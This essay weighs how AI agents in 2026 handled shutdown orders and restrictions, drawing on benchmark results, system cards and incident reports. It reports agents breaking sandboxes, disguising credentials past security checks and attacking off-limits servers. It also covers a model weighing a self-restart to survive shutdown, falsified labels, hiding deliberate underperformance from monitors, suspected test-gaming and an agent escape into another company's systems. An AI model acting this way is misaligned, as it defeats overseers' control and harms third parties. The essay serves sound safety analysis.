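*ShutdownMod*, published in October 2026, removes some of the ambiguity by giving the agent a tool to check who sent a request to stop by verifying its digital signature. The researchers inserted the request at a random point in recordings of agents at work. They tested seven models on 150 tasks, with six kinds of request and ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests.

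Most of the models nearly always stopped. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 disobeyed in at most 0.3% of tests in any of the three task collections. Qwen 3.8 27B, a relatively small model that anyone can download, disobeyed in 11.7% of tests in one collection. In the earlier study, by contrast, the most capable models resisted the most, so size and capability seem to matter less than what developers train a model to do.

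The researchers also ran the tests without giving the agent a way to verify the request to stop. Separately, they hid fake stop requests, which the agent should ignore, in files it would read during its work. The table gives the results for a collection of command-line tasks.

| Model | Disobeyed, with verification | Disobeyed, without it | Fake requests obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
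| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable had a 23% disobedience rate, but it was also among the hardest agents to fool. Gemini stopped for nearly anyone. A robot that did the same would obey its owner, Harriet, but it would also obey a burglar who shouted "stop" through the letterbox. A low rate of disobedience is therefore good only if the system can tell its owner from a stranger.

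Verifying requests didn't entirely prevent disobedience. In recordings of real programmers' sessions, 61% of the disobedient responses came after the tool had confirmed that the request was genuine. Kimi, for example, confirmed one request and then asked to postpone the shutdown because it had finished a repair but not submitted it. In the command-line tasks, most disobedient agents issued the next command without openly refusing, so an owner who watched only for refusals would miss the disobedience.

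Grok 4.6 obeyed far more often in the newer test than Grok 4 had in the maths experiment, but the two tests differ too much to show a trend. The newer test measures whether an agent stops when told to, and gives it no opportunity to disable the stopping mechanism beforehand. The researchers who ran it point out that an agent would get a perfect score if it manipulated its operator into never telling it to stop.

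### From Sol to Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same tests. Besides shutdown, the tests cover whether a model respects restrictions, reports its work honestly and takes only the actions its user has permitted.

| Test | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a safety monitor's refusal | 5% | 0% |
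| Tried to get round a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits server when stuck on a very hard task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused harm such as unauthorised payments in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Same, with rules on when to ask permission | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Falsified data labels in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |
| Drew a serious misconduct flag in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

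Sol also misrepresented its work in coding tasks about four times as often as Astra. The test designers chose many of these situations to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages don't show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. But the percentages all moved in the same direction, and OpenAI built the first two tests only after finishing Astra's training.

OpenAI ran most of these tests itself, but Apollo Research, an outside auditor, produced the figures for data labels. Another outside auditor, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), got a less favourable result when it put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, sometimes using invented identities to win the trust of software developers. It often asked permission first, but sometimes went ahead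 after receiving only an automated message. AISI found Astra more likely to make such attacks than Sol or GPT-5.5, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

When AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, attacks fell to two in 500. Clear orders also removed most of the disobedience in the shutdown experiments. But Barnett's robot is supposed to respect basic moral norms without a list of them, just as a human cleaner is expected not to steal the neighbours' better vacuum cleaner even if nobody has forbidden it.

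### Models that suspect a test

Astra may also have behaved better because it detected that it was being tested. Apollo found that 41% of Astra's samples at one reasoning setting mentioned this possibility, compared with 28% of GPT-5.5's at the same setting. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 51%. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misconduct weren't substantial evidence of alignment or misalignment. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on LessWrong, refuses to rule out that Astra is faking.

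If Astra were as dishonest as Sol, it would falsify data in 36% of runs whenever it didn't suspect a test. To bring the measured rate down to 0.17%, it would have to suspect a test, and behave honestly because of it, in about 99.5% of runs. It voiced suspicion in at most about half of Apollo's samples. So either Astra is more honest than Sol in this task, or it suspects tests much more often than it writes down.

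The second possibility is hard to dismiss, because OpenAI reports that Astra reveals less information that could incriminate it in its written reasoning than earlier models did, and has more control over what it writes there. When instructed to do badly on purpose, Astra could hide from OpenAI's monitors that it was doing so. Reading a model's reasoning has therefore become a less reliable way for developers to check whether it suspects a test.

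A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is. Astra often considered whether AISI's hacking challenge was a simulation, and sometimes noticed actual mistakes in the challenge. If it attacked only targets that it correctly believed to be imaginary, the 60 attacks are weak evidence of what it would do to real ones. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the report.

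Replaying ordinary work reduces the problem of models recognising tests. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and had Sol and Astra each continue from the same point. Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned this, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is probably the best evidence that Astra's improvement is real, although either model may have suspected a test without saying so. ShutdownMod also used recordings of real work, which outside judges found harder to recognise as tests than standard benchmarks.

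Transformer quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, as saying that he does "not find it encouraging" when specific bad behaviours go from a high rate to about zero between two models. A developer can produce such a drop by training against those behaviours, so the drop doesn't show how the model behaves in other situations. OpenAI says it didn't build training tasks to imitate its off-limits server test, though it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

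凤凰网's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026) reports an OpenAI disclosure from October about a shutdown that wasn't a test. A model working as a researcher's assistant read in a chat that a system update would shut it down. It considered setting up an outside job to restart itself, but dropped the idea. Instead it saved handover notes, warned the researcher about the interruption and asked for an access key it needed to move to the new system. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, didn't consider this misaligned, but thought a model that prepares for shutdown could make other incidents worse.

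### Longer jobs

An agent with more time has more chances to find a way around a restriction. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model trained to work alone for very long periods. When earlier models ran into the limits of their sandbox, they usually stopped and went back to the user, but the new model often kept trying.

In one case OpenAI had asked the model to improve the training of a small language model and to post the results only on the company's internal chat. The public benchmark it was using came with instructions to post results on a public website. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, and spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox so that it could post there. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. They had obeyed partly because they lacked persistence and skill, and that obedience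 disappeared in a more capable model. According to Barnett's third premise, this shouldn't happen with a sound method.

In another case, a security check blocked the model from using a credential, so the model disguised the credential to get it past the check and said openly that this was why. This is a fairly exact example of what Tyre predicted in 2023, that an agent pursuing an aim would find ways round its rules. But a strategic schemer would presumably have hidden what it was doing.

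OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long jobs, so a restriction from the first hour might have little effect by the tenth. Training them to remember better kept them aligned for longer. OpenAI had paused access to the model, and restored limited access after adding this training and a monitor that reviews each job as a whole. Several weeks later, OpenAI had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

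Other evidence on timing is mixed. In ShutdownMod's software-repair tasks, disobedience rose from 0.3% near the beginning of a recording to 1.2% near the end, partly because agents kept going to finish work that was almost done. In the command-line tasks it peaked in the middle and then fell, and in the real programmers' sessions it hardly changed. These recordings are also much shorter than the jobs that caused OpenAI's trouble, so they don't show whether an agent on a job of several weeks would be harder to stop.

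### The break-in at Hugging Face

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while still trying to complete the evaluation. According to *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary on OpenAI's technical report, the agents already had a habit of exploiting how their tasks were scored. Some agents facing impossible tasks found a message board and began using it to divide up the work and trade tasks.

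On one reading, this shows that nobody had ever solved constraint-following at roughly human level. Most people don't need a written rule telling them not to break into another company to do well in a test, and Barnett's robot wouldn't either. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, seems to take a similar view. Park reports in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Says No Lab Has Solved Alignment* that Pachocki cites the break-in as evidence of a gap between goal alignment and value alignment, roughly the difference between working towards what people asked for and caring about what they care about.

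On the other reading, the break-in was a serious but ordinary engineering failure. Developers had rewarded agents for getting results, contained them badly and not watched them closely enough. OpenAI responded with better isolation, less internet access, stricter alignment requirements throughout a model's development and much more monitoring. According to the commentary, reasonable monitoring, including the kind OpenAI already used for its customers' traffic, would have caught the agents.

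Later tests of Astra mostly support the second reading. On tasks like those in the evaluation, Sol speculated about contacting other agents in 43% of the runs that OpenAI sampled, and Astra in under 4%. When OpenAI planted a message board full of improper instructions, Sol followed them 52% of the time and Astra never did. But Astra still made some of AISI's simulated attacks, which closely resemble the July break-in. OpenAI had corrected the behaviour in the cases it knew about, but only partly in a new one. The first reading therefore seems right about the July agents, and it is uncertain how far the correction extends.

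### The model that OpenAI held back

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised scope without checking with the user. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks.

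This is the clearest case of obedience getting worse as capability improved. The new model was less prone to giving up before a task was done, a fault OpenAI calls "model laziness". Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, connected this improvement to the decline in obedience, saying it was difficult to balance pushing through obstacles against staying within permitted limits. Similarly, if training rewards a household robot for getting past stuck doors to clean the rooms behind them, the robot also has to learn which doors are locked for a reason. People who think constraint-following was never solved can argue that this conflict will return whenever developers make agents more persistent.

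People who blame a training fault can cite OpenAI's plans for the model. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will look for the cause, keep the same base model and retrain it with rewards for the right behaviour. That makes sense only if OpenAI believes the fault came from the later training. Failed training runs aren't unusual either. The AI blogger thezvi notes that Anthropic had to rewind the training of its Mythos model because of an alignment mistake. OpenAI also found the fault before any customer had the model.

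But in a report on misalignment that Engadget quotes, OpenAI itself said that the industry hadn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

### How often, and how much harm

Most of these figures are rates, and a falling rate doesn't always mean less danger. Suppose one household robot ignores an instruction in 2% of jobs and does $50 of damage each time. The average cost is $1 a job. A more capable robot ignores an instruction in only 0.05% of jobs, but it manages the family's bank account and does $100,000 of damage each time. Its average cost is $50 a job, even though it disobeys one-fortieth as often.

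Software agents have moved in the same direction. A model that tried to get out of its sandbox did no harm if it couldn't find a weakness. In 2026, agents reached real companies and, according to Engadget, Australia's public health insurance system. Engadget also reports more than 50 cases in which OpenAI's agents posted pictures from users on photo-sharing sites. Even at Astra's rate of 0.063%, a million tasks would produce about 630 serious flags if they were like the ones OpenAI replayed.

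A flag is also an imprecise measure of harm. OpenAI reserved its highest level for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan, and neither Sol nor Astra reached it in the replayed tasks. The serious flags covered behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as changing a safeguard to deploy code. When its machine hung, the long-running model tried to stop every process it had permission to stop. The command timed out before it ran, so the result depended on the timeout as much as on the model. OpenAI counted the incident as minor.

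An agent's permissions therefore matter as much as how often it disobeys. In ShutdownMod's benchmark tests, an agent's disobedient command had no effect because the software never executed it, but the same command in a company's live systems could delete the company's records. An owner can limit the damage by giving a robot no access to the bank account, as long as the robot can't obtain access on its own, but the most persistent agents have got better at finding ways to do that.

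### Whether the prediction held

Nobody measured corrigibility with these tests in 2023, so it's impossible to say exactly whether it stayed constant. If the prediction is only about obeying a clear order to stop from a verified user, it has held up well. The best models of 2026 almost always comply with such orders, although they plan and act far more than GPT-4 did.

Barnett forecast more specifically that even a GPT-5 or GPT-6 that understood its situation well probably wouldn't resist shutdown by default. GPT-5 did resist by default in the maths experiment, but it stopped resisting entirely when the user told it to allow shutdown. So he was wrong about the default, at least while a task was unfinished, but right that getting the model to comply would be easy.

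Corrigibility also includes honesty about work and respect for limits, and these rose and fell from model to model. OpenAI's long-running model was worse than earlier ones until OpenAI retrained it, Astra was better than Sol on most tests, and GPT-6.1 was worse than its predecessor. OpenAI has trained a good deal of corrigibility into its newer models, as Barnett expected, but it has had to do so again after each advance in persistence and has twice withdrawn a model in the process.

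His critics were more accurate on this point. Kokotajlo doubted that the existing methods would keep working through the training that turns assistants into agents, and they often needed repair to do so. But he expected the severe problems to come from systems that could pursue ambitious goals as well as people can. The failures of 2026 don't yet show goals of that kind, since the agents were mostly overdoing jobs that people had given them.

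OpenAI's attempt to retrain the base model behind GPT-6.1 should provide some more evidence. If the next version keeps 6.1's persistence and stays within its scope on tests that OpenAI hasn't trained against, Barnett's view that corrigibility is easy to train into models will look stronger. If it stays within its scope only by giving up sooner, the trade-off Jain describes probably isn't just a fault in one training run.
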